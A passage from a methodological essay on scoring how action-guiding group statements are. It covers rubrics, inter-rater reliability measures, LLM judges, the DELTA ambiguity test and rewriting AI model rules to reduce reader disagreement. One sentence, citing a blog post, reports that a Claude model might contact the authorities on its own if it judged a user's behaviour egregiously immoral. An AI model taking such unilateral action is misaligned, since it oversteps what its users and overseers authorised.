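The three components have equal weight because the researchers found no strong theoretical reason to favour any of them. S scores 3 for specificity, 0 for justification because it gives no reasons, and 1 for acknowledgment because the exemption accommodates small employers. Its total is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. V scores 0, 0 and 1, a total of about 0.33. Suppose the group adds a reason to V: "Wages should be fair to workers and affordable for employers, because underpaid workers cannot cover the rent and bankrupt firms employ nobody." With full marks for justification, V now scores (0 + 1 + 1)/3, the same as S, although it still does not help the minister choose a wage. This total may be a fair measure of how well students argue, which is closer to the purpose of *Agora*, but action-guidingness has to be judged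 by the specificity score alone.

Raters may also score the same statement differently. Shiffman and colleagues want GLIA users to discuss every divergent rating and try to reach consensus. Dedios and colleagues instead counted an item as "no" if one expert answered "yes" and another "no". Under this rule, four of the eight recommendations they examined failed on executability and three on decidability. The rule is meant to catch every possible obstacle, but it makes the result depend on the number of raters, which was either one or two for each guideline in the study. If an expert wrongly answers "no" one time in ten, a sound recommendation fails an item 10 percent of the time with one expert and 19 percent with two who err independently.

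Low and colleagues take averages, first over ten deliberations and then, for their main results, over the two judges. An average is convenient but can hide a split. Four raters who all give a statement a 3 produce the same average as two who give it a 1 and two who give it a 5, and in the second case the raters have probably understood the rubric in different ways. Publishing the individual scores solves this problem. (The matter of how often raters differ comes up in "How far raters agree".)

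The topic affects scores too. Students who used the full version of *Agora* averaged 67.9 out of 100 for specificity and actionability when they wrote about the minimum wage, but only 44.0 on whether firms should favour domestic applicants. They may have known less about hiring, or they may have been tired, since everyone did the minimum wage first. Either way, if one group's statement on wages scores higher than another group's statement on hiring, that doesn't show the first group was better at drafting. Low and colleagues avoid this problem by running all their methods on the same ten deliberations.

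### Making the rater write down the decision

A rater can give S a 4 because it sounds official, without having tried to use it to decide anything. A stricter variant prevents this by giving the rater a list of follow-up decisions along with the statement. For each decision, she writes down the choice she derives and quotes the words that support it, or marks the decision as unsettled if she finds no such words. The score is the share of decisions that the statement settles.

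For S, the rater answers the question about the level with "two-thirds of median earnings" and can quote those exact words. She rejects a permanent exemption and quotes "for two years". She finds nothing to quote on a lower rate for workers under 21, so S settles two of the three decisions. For V, a rater who favours a high wage might write "60 percent of median earnings" and quote "fair to workers". Anyone who checks her answer can see that the quotation contains no figure and that she supplied it herself.

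After checking that the quoted words appear in the statement, the rater should also try to defend the opposite choice from the text. In a dispute over a lower minimum wage for young people, for example, both sides could quote "the minimum wage". If she can defend the opposite choice about equally well, the statement does not settle the decision.

GLIA users follow part of this procedure when they restate each recommendation as conditions and actions. Shiffman and colleagues warn that users may need training to do this consistently. But GLIA users have to explain only why a recommendation fails a criterion, whereas raters in the stricter variant have to justify a pass.

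Restating S in this way reveals a problem that a quick rating could miss. The exemption becomes "If a firm has under ten staff, then for two years it does not have to pay...", and the rater has to finish the sentence. Small firms might be exempt only from the increase, and still owe their workers half of median earnings, or they might be exempt from the minimum wage altogether. It is also unclear whether the two years begin when the law passes or in 2029. A civil servant could not draft the regulation without knowing these things, so a rater who had given S a 4 might lower it to a 3.

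The stricter variant takes more time, and someone has to write a fair list of decisions before the rating begins. LLM judges reduce the time needed. A simple program can confirm that the words they quote occur in the statement, but a person still has to read at least a sample of the answers to check whether those words support the choice.

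## How far raters agree

One rater gives S a 4 and another gives it a 3. If raters differ like this on most statements, a statement's score depends largely on who rated it. Researchers check for this by measuring inter-rater reliability, which is how far independent raters agree on a statement's score beyond what chance would produce.

### Why percent agreement misleads

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of statements that two raters score identically. Suppose raters A and B read 100 statements about wages and answer yes or no to whether a minister could set the minimum wage from each statement alone. They then do the same with a second batch of 100.

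| | Mostly vague batch | Mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say no | 90 | 46 |
| Both say yes | 2 | 46 |
| Only A says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Only B says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

The raters agree on 92 percent of the statements in both batches, but in the vague batch this means very little. Each of them says no to 94 statements there. Even if they answered without reading, they would both say no to 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.4 percent, of the statements and both say yes to another 0.4 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters exceed this chance level:

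kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. For the vague batch it is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. In the mixed batch each rater says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.84.

Real collections of statements tend to resemble the vague batch. In *Deep Ordinal Regression for Pledge Specificity Prediction*, Subramanian, Cohn and Baldwin (2019) sorted over 12,000 sentences from Australian election manifestos into seven levels, from "not a pledge" to "detailed pledge". The lowest level held 67 percent of the sentences. Two raters who assigned levels at random in the same proportions would agree on 47 percent of the sentences. If all seven levels were equally common, they would agree on 14 percent.

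A minister is looking for the few specific statements, and percent agreement hides how poorly A and B agree on them. In the vague batch, ten statements get a yes from at least one rater, but only two of those get a yes from both.

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mix of statements. Suppose somebody adds 40 statements as clear-cut as "Set the minimum wage at 60 percent of median earnings" to the vague batch, and both raters say yes to all of them. Kappa rises to 0.87, although A and B are no better at judging the difficult statements. A study should therefore publish the full table of answers along with kappa.

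### Measures for other kinds of ratings

Cohen's kappa counts every disagreement equally. This makes sense for yes-or-no answers, but on a five-level rubric, ratings of 3 and 4 for the same statement differ only slightly, while ratings of 1 and 5 mean the raters read it in completely different ways. Weighted kappa accounts for the distance between ratings. The gap between 1 and 5 counts four times as much as the gap between 3 and 4 with linear weights, and sixteen times as much with squared weights, so a study has to report which weights it used.

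Both versions of kappa compare two raters who have scored the same statements. Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it works with any number of raters, with missing answers, and with yes-or-no, ordered or numerical ratings. It would suit the GLIA, where answers of "?" leave gaps in the data.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the statements, rather than from differences between raters or random error. The two main versions are consistency and absolute agreement. If one rater always scores statements exactly one level lower than another, the absolute-agreement version counts that gap as error. The consistency version does not count it, because both raters put the statements in the same order. Consistency is enough for choosing the best of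 several drafts, but a group that will publish only statements that reach level 4 needs absolute agreement.

| Ratings | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, two raters | Cohen's kappa |
| Ordered levels, two raters | Weighted kappa |
| More than two raters, or missing answers | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores from several raters, especially for averaging | ICC |

The ICC treats the steps of a scale as equal in size, which is doubtful for most rubrics. Subramanian and colleagues point out that their seven levels do not form a single numerical scale. The version of alpha for ordered data does not make this assumption.

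### How many raters are enough

A group can get a more dependable score by averaging several raters, because their individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average from the reliability *r* of a single rater and the number of raters *k*:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.4, which is poor, the average of five raters has a reliability of (5 × 0.4) / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 0.77. Ten raters would reach 0.87, so the second five add much less than the first five.

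Real raters can be less reliable than that. In *Development and Validation of a Tool to Assess the Quality of Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations*, Brouwers, Spithoff and colleagues (2020) tested AGREE-REX, a tool for judging whether a guideline's recommendations are credible and implementable. Each volunteer scored one guideline, and each guideline had two raters. The predicted reliability was 0.47 for the average of two raters and 0.69 for the average of five. Working backwards with the formula gives about 0.31 for a single rater, so reaching 0.8 would take about nine. AGREE-REX covers more than action-guidingness, including the evidence behind a recommendation and the values of patients, so raters of short group statements might be more reliable. But instructions from the CDC, the US public health agency, suggest teams of only two to five people for the electronic GLIA, and even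 five would be too few to reach 0.8 if GLIA raters were as unreliable as these.

The same study also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, which a reader could easily mistake for a measure of agreement between raters. Cronbach's alpha measures whether scores on the items of a questionnaire rise and fall together. If a lenient rater gives a guideline high marks on all eleven items and a strict rater gives it low marks on all of them, alpha will be high even though the raters disagree on every item.

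The meaning of a published ICC also depends on whether it describes one rater or the average of several. *Clinical practice guidelines on nutrition management in head and neck cancer* reports an ICC of 0.78 among four reviewers for clarity of presentation, the lowest of the six qualities they rated, and describes it as good. If that figure is for the average of the four, the reliability of a single reviewer would be only about 0.47.

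The formula assumes that the raters make their mistakes independently. Five runs of the same language model do not count as five independent raters, because they share the model's biases. Averaging reduces the random variation between runs, but if the model overrates statements that contain official-sounding names, the average ratings for those statements will also be too high.

### Agreement between LLM judges

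Low and colleagues reduced this problem by using two judges from different companies. Under their earlier prompt, the Anthropic judge gave 95 percent of the statements a 2, so no measure of agreement could have been informative. A second judge that gave 2s equally often would have agreed with it on at least 90 percent of the statements by chance alone.

With the full rubric, the judges still differed by one level on the most specific method, which prompted a model to name who does what by when. The OpenAI judge gave its statements 3.9 on average, and the Anthropic judge gave them 2.9. In the rubric, the first score means a civil servant could almost start drafting, and the second means something important is missing. The Anthropic judge scored all ten methods lower, by about 0.6 on average.

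The two judges agreed much better on which methods were more actionable than others. Across the ten methods, their averages correlate at 0.97. Without the one very specific method, the correlation falls to about 0.80, which is still high. The three methods with the best combinations of actionability and representativeness also came in the same order with both judges. But the second and third differ by only 0.1 in actionability, and since each average covers ten statements, that amounts to one statement scored one level higher. The order changes further down, where one method is tied for fourth place under the Anthropic judge's ratings and for eighth under the OpenAI judge's.

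The judges disagreed far more about whether a specific statement represents the participants than about how high to score it for actionability. Each judge compared a method's statement with a baseline statement from each participant's point of view, and Low and colleagues counted only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two statements. The most specific method beat the baseline in 26 percent of these comparisons with the OpenAI judge and in 87 percent with the Anthropic judge. The earlier swings that depended on which model had written a statement were also in representativeness. Actionability scores could depend on the writing model too, for example if a judge rates its own company's phrasing as more concrete, so it was sensible to have a single model write the statements for all the methods.

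Two language models can also agree with each other but differ from people. Zhu and colleagues gave language models the same summaries and instructions as their human raters. The models' scores never correlated with the human ones above 0.4, and on policy approval the correlation was at best about 0.35. A much smaller model the researchers trained on human ratings averaged about 0.48. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

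Part of the shortfall may come from the human ratings. If a single human rating has a reliability of 0.4, even a perfect judge could correlate with it at no more than the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63. Agreement was much higher when Zhu and colleagues averaged the ratings for each of the five models that had written the summaries. The trained judge's ranking of these models on policy approval then had a rank correlation of 0.9 with the human raters' ranking. With only five models, this means that the two rankings differed by one swap between neighbouring models.

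Human raters can also reasonably disagree about whether they approve of a policy, since some support higher tariffs and others oppose them. Such disagreement should be less common when raters are asked what a minister could decide from the text, but that needs testing.

### Agreement reached in a meeting

There may be no published kappa or ICC for the GLIA. When Shiffman and colleagues introduced it in 2005, they acknowledged that they had not yet established its inter-rater reliability or whether the same rater would give the same answers twice. They reported that their own team needed very little discussion to agree on the problems in the draft guideline on ear fluid, and that at least two raters had noticed each problem. But these raters had designed the checklist, and other people may interpret its questions differently.

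Van Dijk, Nelen and colleagues (2011) describe a larger trial in *The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology guideline*. Ten experts applied the electronic GLIA to the 36 recommendations of a fertility society's guideline on endometriosis, a disease that can cause pain and infertility. The eight who reported their time took four hours on average, and one of them took eight hours. Two experts didn't finish; one rated 25 recommendations and the other rated seven.

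Each expert then received her own answers and a count of how the others had answered. The panel discussed the discrepancies in a one-hour teleconference and decided by majority whether a recommendation met each criterion. The final report lists 69 barriers to carrying out the recommendations and 501 points in their favour, plus 12 borderline items on which the experts split by a single vote. The panel set aside five of the 36 "recommendations" because they contained no condition or action to rate. A panel that rates group statements could do the same with V.

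Van Dijk and colleagues report the panel's decisions but no measure of how far the experts agreed beforehand. The experts' answers to a separate question, about whether the guideline as a whole was implementable, suggest that they differed quite a lot. The answers ranged from 2 to 5 on a five-point scale, with a median of 4.

A meeting like this can improve the decisions, since someone may point out a detail that the others missed. But it raises agreement even when the decisions don't improve. If six experts say yes and four say no, the six may persuade the four, and the panel then records a single verdict. A different panel might have started with four yeses and six noes and reached the opposite verdict. Some members may also have more influence than others. In the endometriosis study, two of the ten members had helped to develop the guideline they were rating.

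Raters can easily avoid this problem by scoring every statement alone before they meet. Whoever runs the study can calculate reliability from those scores, then hold the meeting and publish the scores from before and after it. If the meeting leads to clearer instructions, the raters need to test them on new statements. The two coders in *Agora* revised their instructions until their scores converged, but this only showed that they could agree on 12 statements they had already discussed, which is easier than agreeing on new ones.

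Another option is to compare whole panels. Shiffman and colleagues asked two groups of guideline experts, with 10 and 11 members, to rank three recommendations by how easy they would be to carry out. After discussion, both groups settled on the same ranking. This is only slightly better evidence than unanimity within a group, because two groups that ranked three items at random would match one time in six, and the researchers had picked recommendations that differed widely in difficulty.

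### Election pledges

Political scientists do something similar when they decide which sentences in a manifesto count as pledges. *The fulfillment of parties' election pledges* (Thomson, 2016) reports on a twelve-country project that counted a commitment as a pledge if it was detailed enough for researchers to test whether the party had kept it. This is close to asking whether a reader could tell which government actions are consistent with the sentence. By this standard V would not count, but S would, because anyone could check in 2029 whether the wage had reached two-thirds of median earnings.

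In his doctoral thesis, Mueller found that nine scholars who study pledges recognised far fewer sentences as pledges than did more than 90 crowd workers who had received instructions. The two groups' answers became more similar once he took into account how vague people found each sentence. A plausible explanation is that both groups notice the vagueness, but the scholars tolerate less of it in a pledge. If so, a scale with several levels would lose less information than a yes-or-no question, because raters with different thresholds could still rank the sentences alike.

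Subramanian and colleagues, who used a scale with several levels, report that their annotators agreed about as much as those in related studies. In other work on manifestos, researchers have no agreement to report because, according to *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, nearly every manifesto in the largest collection of estimated party positions was coded only once, by one person. Anyone who has one person score a set of group statements likewise cannot tell whether a second person would have given the same scores.

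### Why raters disagree

A low kappa or ICC can have several causes, which call for different remedies. These causes are easier to tell apart if raters write down both a score and the decision they derive from the statement.

If two raters derive the same decision from S but one gives it a 3 and the other a 4, the rubric is probably unclear. They agree that S doesn't explain how to count part-timers and differ only on whether this should lower its rating by a level. More examples help, particularly of borderline statements. Only two of the ten experts in the endometriosis study found the GLIA's questions easy to understand and apply, and the panel asked for more scoring examples. Even an established definition can need clarifying. Several studies define a pledge as a clear commitment whose fulfilment researchers can verify, and *Narrow but underdetermined* criticises that definition.

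Sometimes a rater doesn't know a relevant fact, such as whether employment law already defines "staff". When the endometriosis panel had such gaps, its clinical experts helped to resolve the question marks. Adding more raters who don't know the law would not help, and they could agree by all making the same wrong guess.

A rater's politics can also affect her score. A trade unionist and a café owner could both give V a high score because each thinks it obviously supports their own side. Percent agreement would then be perfect, and only the decisions they wrote down would show that they had read V in opposite ways. Besides asking for those decisions, a study should include people from both sides on the panel. It should also ask for their own opinions after they have scored the statements, to check whether supporters of a policy give systematically higher scores than opponents.

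The last possibility is that the text has two readings, as the exemption in S does. Van Dijk and colleagues found a similar problem in a recommendation that mentioned "prolonged treatment" without specifying how long that was. Here the raters have done nothing wrong. Training them to choose the same reading would improve the kappa and conceal a defect that the group needs to fix. (Application tests treat this kind of disagreement among readers as the thing to measure, as described in "Testing whether readers derive the same decision".)

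### Raters can agree and be wrong

Ratings can be reliable without being valid, because raters can all make the same mistake. Any careful rater using the Habermolt rubric would give a 4 to the invented statement about an annual report on fair pay, although the statement settles none of the three decisions about the minimum wage. If the rubric gives high scores for the wrong thing, better training makes raters more consistent without making their ratings more valid.

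Raters can agree perfectly and still measure specificity poorly. Two raters who only counted words would always agree, giving a kappa of 1, but when Subramanian and colleagues used sentence length as a measure of specificity, its correlation with the hand-coded levels was only 0.21.

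## Testing whether readers derive the same decision

Even if raters learn to give S the same score, the exemption in S still has two readings. An application test can expose this ambiguity by having readers with different backgrounds and interests decide the same concrete cases from the statement. The researcher treats disagreement as the test's result rather than a flaw in it, and measures how often the readers' verdicts conflict.

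This makes sense only if the disagreements reflect more than carelessness. Dong and colleagues cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), who studied a similar task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. On many items, the disagreement persisted even when the researchers collected more answers or provided more context. Apparently these items had more than one plausible reading.

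### From two questions to a score

Dong and colleagues call their test DELTA, for Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity. Each reader answers two yes-or-no questions about every case: whether the text permits it and whether the text prohibits it. One question would be enough if texts covered every case, but a reader may want to answer no to both, as with the student who uses AI to quiz herself under a policy about homework. The researchers therefore combine the two answers into one verdict, counting yes as 1 and no as 0:

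x = (permits + (1 − prohibits)) / 2

A reader who finds the case permitted has an x of 1, and one who finds it prohibited has an x of 0. Two noes give 0.5. The average of x over all readers is x̄, and the score for the case is

case score = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

If x̄ is the chance that a randomly chosen reader gives a positive verdict, two readers chosen independently conflict with probability 2x̄(1 − x̄). This probability is at most one half, so the case score doubles it to give a scale from 0 to 1. The DELTA score of a text is the mean of its case scores, and a higher score means more ambiguity.

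Suppose ten readers apply S to three cases. In the first, a bakery with eight full-time and two half-time workers claims the exemption for firms with fewer than ten staff. Eight readers count ten people and say S rules this out, while two count the half-time workers as one full-time job, get nine, and say S permits it. The second case is a lower rate for workers under 21, and all ten readers answer no to both questions. The third is a permanent exemption for small firms, which all ten say S rules out.

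| Case | x̄ | Case score | Indecision | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Lower rate for under-21s | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Permanent exemption | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean is 1.64 / 3, or about 0.55.

The last two columns always add up to the case score. Indecision within readers is the average of 4x(1 − x), so only readers whose x is 0.5 contribute to it. Disagreement between readers is four times the variance of x. If two of the eight readers who rejected the bakery's claim had been undecided instead, the case would have scored 0.84, with 0.2 from indecision and 0.64 from disagreement.

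The split helps the group decide what to repair. The group can settle the bakery's case by defining "staff", but it still has to decide what to do about young workers. Chen and Zhang (2023) found that, for group judgments in general, giving people more context reduced their individual uncertainty, while discussion reduced the disagreement between them.

The case of the under-21s gets the highest possible score even though all ten readers agree that S does not cover it. This fits the working definition above, which counts such an option as unsettled.

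### The campus speech study

Dong and colleagues tried the method on people, using 20 invented university policies on speech. The policies ranged from the statement "The university affirms its commitment to truth" to a ban, based on an American legal test, on expression that is both directed at inciting imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. The 20 cases were paraphrased from databases of real campus controversies. In one, a part-time mathematics instructor had added the word "nonviolently" to the oath of allegiance the state required of her. In another, an emeritus professor of medicine had publicly supported physician-assisted suicide.

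Thirty American adults read each policy: ten who identified as Republicans, ten as Democrats and ten as Independents. Each participant applied two policies to all 20 cases, so the design needed about 300 people. The instructions were to apply the policy as written, like a referee, to set aside personal views of the speech and the policy, and to assume that no other policy was in effect. The researchers replaced the seven percent of participants who failed an attention check.

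The referee instruction would also suit group statements, although nobody can be sure that readers leave their own opinions out. The participants' speed is more of a concern, because the median participant finished in 18 minutes, which allows at most 27 seconds per case. A civil servant drafting a regulation would read more slowly, which might resolve some of the conflicts but also raise questions a quick reader could miss, such as when the two years in S begin.

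### Simulated cases and readers

Every new text needs its own panel, which is expensive for a group with dozens of draft statements. Dong and colleagues therefore built a version of the test in which language models write the cases and take the place of the readers.

To create the cases, the researchers give GPT-5 two of the texts being compared and ask it to invent three scenarios that comply with the first and violate the second. Because the texts usually have similar aims, GPT-5 has to base the scenarios on small differences between them, where readers are likely to disagree. The researchers do this for 30 pairs, then randomly select 40 or 60 of the resulting 90 scenarios.

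The same model generates 30 readers in pairs with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist. The researchers had it add four sentences to each description because bare labels had produced too narrow a range of answers. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answers both questions for every reader and case.

One run used statements from the Habermas Machine on whether to reduce the number of people in prison. In one case, the proposal was a legal presumption against prison sentences under twelve months for minor, non-violent offences. One reader was a 67-year-old homeowner in Michigan whose car had been stolen and who would accept fewer prisoners only if the savings lowered her property tax bill. The actual participants lived in the United Kingdom, but the prompts left this out. Somebody running the test for a minister would need to specify the country,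 and preferably also the people who will have to apply the statement.

The full test of the campus policies used 20 cases and 30 simulated readers, but smaller samples ranked the policies similarly. With ten cases and ten readers drawn at random, the ranking had an average correlation of 0.87 with the full one, and the correlation passed 0.9 with roughly 15 cases and eight readers. This is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, but the smaller samples came from the same pool as the full design. As Dong and colleagues acknowledge, a new batch of cases or readers could produce a different ranking.

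The comparison with human readers matters more. Across the 20 policies, the simulated and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship), which Dong and colleagues call moderate. This is higher than the correlation they got by asking models to rate each policy's ambiguity directly (see "Whether ratings foretell what readers do"), but it is too low to trust the simulation with a close choice between two drafts.

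The figure could understate how well simulated readers work. The human scores contain sampling error, since each policy had its own 30 readers. The instructions also differed, because people were asked to judge like referees, while the model was asked to think from the reader's "own point of view" before answering. That wording may lead a simulated trade unionist to read her politics into the text, so aligning the two instructions would improve the test.

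However, the simulated readers judged the same 20 real controversies as the people did, so the correlation supports using simulated readers but doesn't test the generated cases. It also comes from a single topic.

Some of the simulated disagreement may be random, because Dong and colleagues set the model to vary its answers and recorded only one answer to each question. Asking the same simulated reader each question twice would show how much of the disagreement is noise. They also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, partly to save money and partly because reasoning tends to make the simulated readers agree. This choice needs more justification than they give. If the readers agree after reasoning about the text, their earlier disagreement may have come from shallow reading, but the model may also stop answering as its assigned reader when it reasons.

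Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, asked language models how a legal text applies to facts. They found that the models' judgments were unstable and differed from people's, which is another reason for caution.

### A panel of models and its entropy

He and colleagues use models as readers for a different reason. Many of the texts they study are written for models to follow. *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a blog post by Nadeem, He and colleagues about the research, gives the example of a Claude model that Anthropic reported might try to contact the authorities if it judged a user's behaviour "egregiously immoral". How often that happens depends on what the model counts as egregious.

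The paper, since published in *PNAS* (2026), rephrases 56 rules from Anthropic's principles for its models as duties, such as "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity." The cases are real exchanges between users and a chatbot, with 5,000 in the main test set. Five openly available models, all from 2025 or earlier, classify the chatbot's response as complying with the rule or not.

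If a share *p* of the panel answers yes, the disagreement on that case is the entropy of the answers:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Like DELTA's case score, this score is 0 for a unanimous panel and 1 for an even split. An 8-to-2 split scores 0.72, compared with 0.64 in DELTA. Both formulas rank the possible splits on any one case in the same order, so the choice between them matters little. A more important difference is that He and colleagues ask only one question, whether the response complies, so a reader who thinks the rule is irrelevant to the case must still answer yes or no.

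For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the tested cases. The panel disagreed most often, in 94 percent of cases, on a rule that a response must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and protection against discrimination. A plausible reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality. A helpful answer about a spreadsheet doesn't discriminate against anyone, but it doesn't clearly recognize a right either, and the models could not mark the rule as irrelevant. DELTA's second question would let readers do so.

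### Changing the rule or instructing its readers

He and colleagues then tried two ways of reducing the disagreement. The first was to leave the rule unchanged and tell all the models how to read it. They adapted twelve reading strategies from the principles American judges use to interpret statutes, such as keeping strictly to the ordinary meaning of the words or considering what the rule was meant to achieve. They tested the strategies on the five rules that divided the panel most.

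| The response must... | Entropy with no strategy | With the best strategy | With the worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most strategies reduced disagreement, but even the best left a lot of it, and no strategy was best for all five rules. Reading for the purpose was one of the two best strategies for the rule about assumptions, but it slightly increased disagreement about the rule on human control. A strategy can also create disagreement on cases where the models had agreed. When He and colleagues subtracted this effect from the improvement on disputed cases, only one of the twelve strategies showed a net improvement for the rule about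 humanity's benefit.

A group could do something similar by attaching a reading instruction to its statement, for example that Parliament remains free to decide anything S does not mention. Readers would then agree that S leaves the rate for young workers to Parliament, and they would know that the group intended this. The instruction would not help the bakery, because S does mention staff.

The second approach is to rewrite the rule. One model applied the rule under each of the twelve strategies, acting as twelve readers, and a smaller model proposed new wordings to make these readers agree. In the more successful variant, the researchers trained the smaller model with a reward for agreement and a penalty for straying from the original text. They rewrote the five rules that had divided the twelve readers most and checked the results on the 5,000 cases, which they had not used in the rewriting.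 The best revisions cut the average entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

Seven people judged whether the revisions had kept the original meaning, and for each of these five, a majority said they had. A cruder variant, which used prompting without training, did worse. It turned the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety. Readers will seldom disagree about whether a response contains a song, but the original rule didn't require one.

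Even an approved revision can alter what a rule requires. One rule began as a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and its entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03 when it became a duty not to "promote or condone" them. Readers could argue about whether a soup recipe does enough to oppose torture, but the recipe obviously complies with the new wording, as do nearly all ordinary conversations. The entropy fell both because the new rule is clearer and because it requires less. He et al. warn that agreement among readers does not guarantee that they have understood the rule as its makers intended.

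The same could happen to S. A drafting tool rewarded only for agreement could delete the exemption. Readers would then no longer disagree about part-timers, but small firms would lose the two years it gave them.

### Choosing the cases

In the bakery example, S scores 0.55, but its score drops to 0.16 if the researcher adds seven cases on which all ten readers give the same clear verdict. DELTA scores are therefore comparable only between texts that the same kind of readers have applied to the same cases.

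Dong and colleagues want realistic cases that are likely to cause debate, because easy ones do not distinguish one text from another. For their final test, He and colleagues instead took a random sample of ordinary conversations. Hard cases are better for finding defects in a draft, while a random sample gives a better idea of how often those defects will matter. For example, a statement on the minimum wage could do badly on hard cases about part-timers and apprentices but still settle what nine out of ten employers have to pay.

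Generating cases from the texts can also easily miss a problem that all the drafts share, because the model looks for differences between two drafts. If every draft exempts firms with "under ten staff", no pair differs on how to count staff, and the bakery may never come up. Dong and colleagues concede that their procedure may overlook cases that no policy author would have anticipated.

The recipient of a group statement is the natural source of test cases. Officials who have not seen the drafts can list the decisions they expect to face, and the researcher can turn each decision into several cases, such as a minimum wage of 50, 60 or 67 percent of median earnings. She should also decide in advance how much weight to give each decision. DELTA weights all cases equally, so a dispute about one bakery counts as much as one about the wage of everyone in the country.

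The questions need equally careful wording. A university policy permits or prohibits things, but a group statement usually recommends them. When Dong and colleagues applied the simulated version to statements from Pol.is and the Habermas Machine, they first asked whether a proposal supports or "is compatible with" the beliefs in the statement. This combines two different relations, since almost any minimum wage is compatible with V, but V supports none in particular. A minister who wants to know what the group recommends should ask readers only about support.

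### Choosing the readers

The results also depend on the choice of readers, as data from He and colleagues show. The equality rule divided the five models more than any other rule, with an entropy of about 0.81. But when a single model read it under different strategies, it was among the five most stable of the 56 rules, with an entropy of at most 0.03. The rule against torture showed the opposite pattern. The five models agreed on it in 76 percent of cases, one of the highest rates, but it was among the rules that caused the most disagreement between reading strategies. A researcher who compared only models would therefore have redrafted a different rule from one who compared only reading strategies.

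Either panel can be suitable, depending on how the rule will be applied. Differences between models matter if five different models will apply it, but differences between strategies may matter more if only one will. For S, the readers should resemble the civil servants, wage inspectors and employers who will use it, and should include some who dislike the policy. Three political camps of ten readers each, as in the campus study, are a sensible start, but a camp may not include anyone who has run a payroll.

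Panel size has a smaller effect. If all verdicts are a clear yes or no, the DELTA score from a random panel of five will on average be a fifth lower than the score from the whole population, while a panel of 30 lowers it by only about three percent. Two statements can safely be compared if both panels are the same size.

### Agreement that the statement did not produce

Readers may agree on a case because they already share an opinion about it. Suppose all ten readers of V say that it rules out a minimum wage of 95 percent of median earnings, so the case scores 0. They might have rejected such a wage without reading V. Similarly, if Republicans and Democrats both say that a university's "commitment to truth" permits the professor's remarks on assisted suicide, they may already share the view that professors can say such things.

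A no-statement control would reveal this. A second group of readers, recruited in the same way, learns what question the group discussed but does not see the statement. They guess for each case whether the group's position would permit it, and the researcher compares their verdicts with those of the readers who saw the statement. If the control readers reject the 95 percent wage as often as the readers of V do, the agreement among V's readers can't be attributed to V. If the control readers split evenly on a permanent exemption for small firms and the readers of S unanimously reject it, S has affected how readers decide that case.

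She needs to compare the verdicts as well as the disagreement scores. The readers without S might all expect the group to support a permanent exemption, while those with S all say it is ruled out. Both sets of readers would score 0 for disagreement, even though S reversed the answer.

Neither Dong and colleagues nor He and colleagues include such a control. Adding one to a simulation only requires removing the statement from the prompt. A study with people needs one more group of readers for each topic, and that group can serve as the control for all the drafts.

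An easier check, which also works for raters, is to ask readers for their own opinions afterwards. The most convincing sign that a statement guides readers is that one of them derives a decision she dislikes. If the café owner wants a permanent exemption and still says that S rules it out, her verdict probably comes from the text.

### A platitude can score zero

Every reader could conclude that the policy on truth permits all 20 cases, because it doesn't forbid anything. Each x̄ would then be 1 and the DELTA score would be 0, the same as for a perfectly clear code of conduct. Readers might instead answer no to both questions, because the policy doesn't address the cases, and then the score would be 1. So whether a platitude is scored as perfectly clear or completely ambiguous can depend on whether readers assume that whatever a policy doesn't forbid is permitted. Telling them that no other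 policy is in effect, as in the campus study, probably encourages that assumption.

This is an inference from the formula, not a result that Dong and colleagues report. It doesn't count against DELTA as a measure of ambiguity, because a text that everyone reads as permitting everything is unambiguous. But such a text doesn't guide anyone, so a test of guidance must also check that verdicts differ between cases.

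The algebra behind the split into indecision and disagreement gives a way to do this. Let *m* be the average of x̄ over all the cases. Then

4*m*(1 − *m*) = DELTA score + 4 × variance of x̄ across cases

The last term, the spread, measures how differently the readers as a group treat the cases. Suppose a researcher tests four options, and S clearly supports two of them and clearly rules out the other two.

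| Statement and readers | x̄ in the four cases | DELTA score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, if everyone reads it as permitting everything | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| V, if readers split evenly on every case | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first reading of V would tie with S on the DELTA score alone, but both readings of V rank last on spread.

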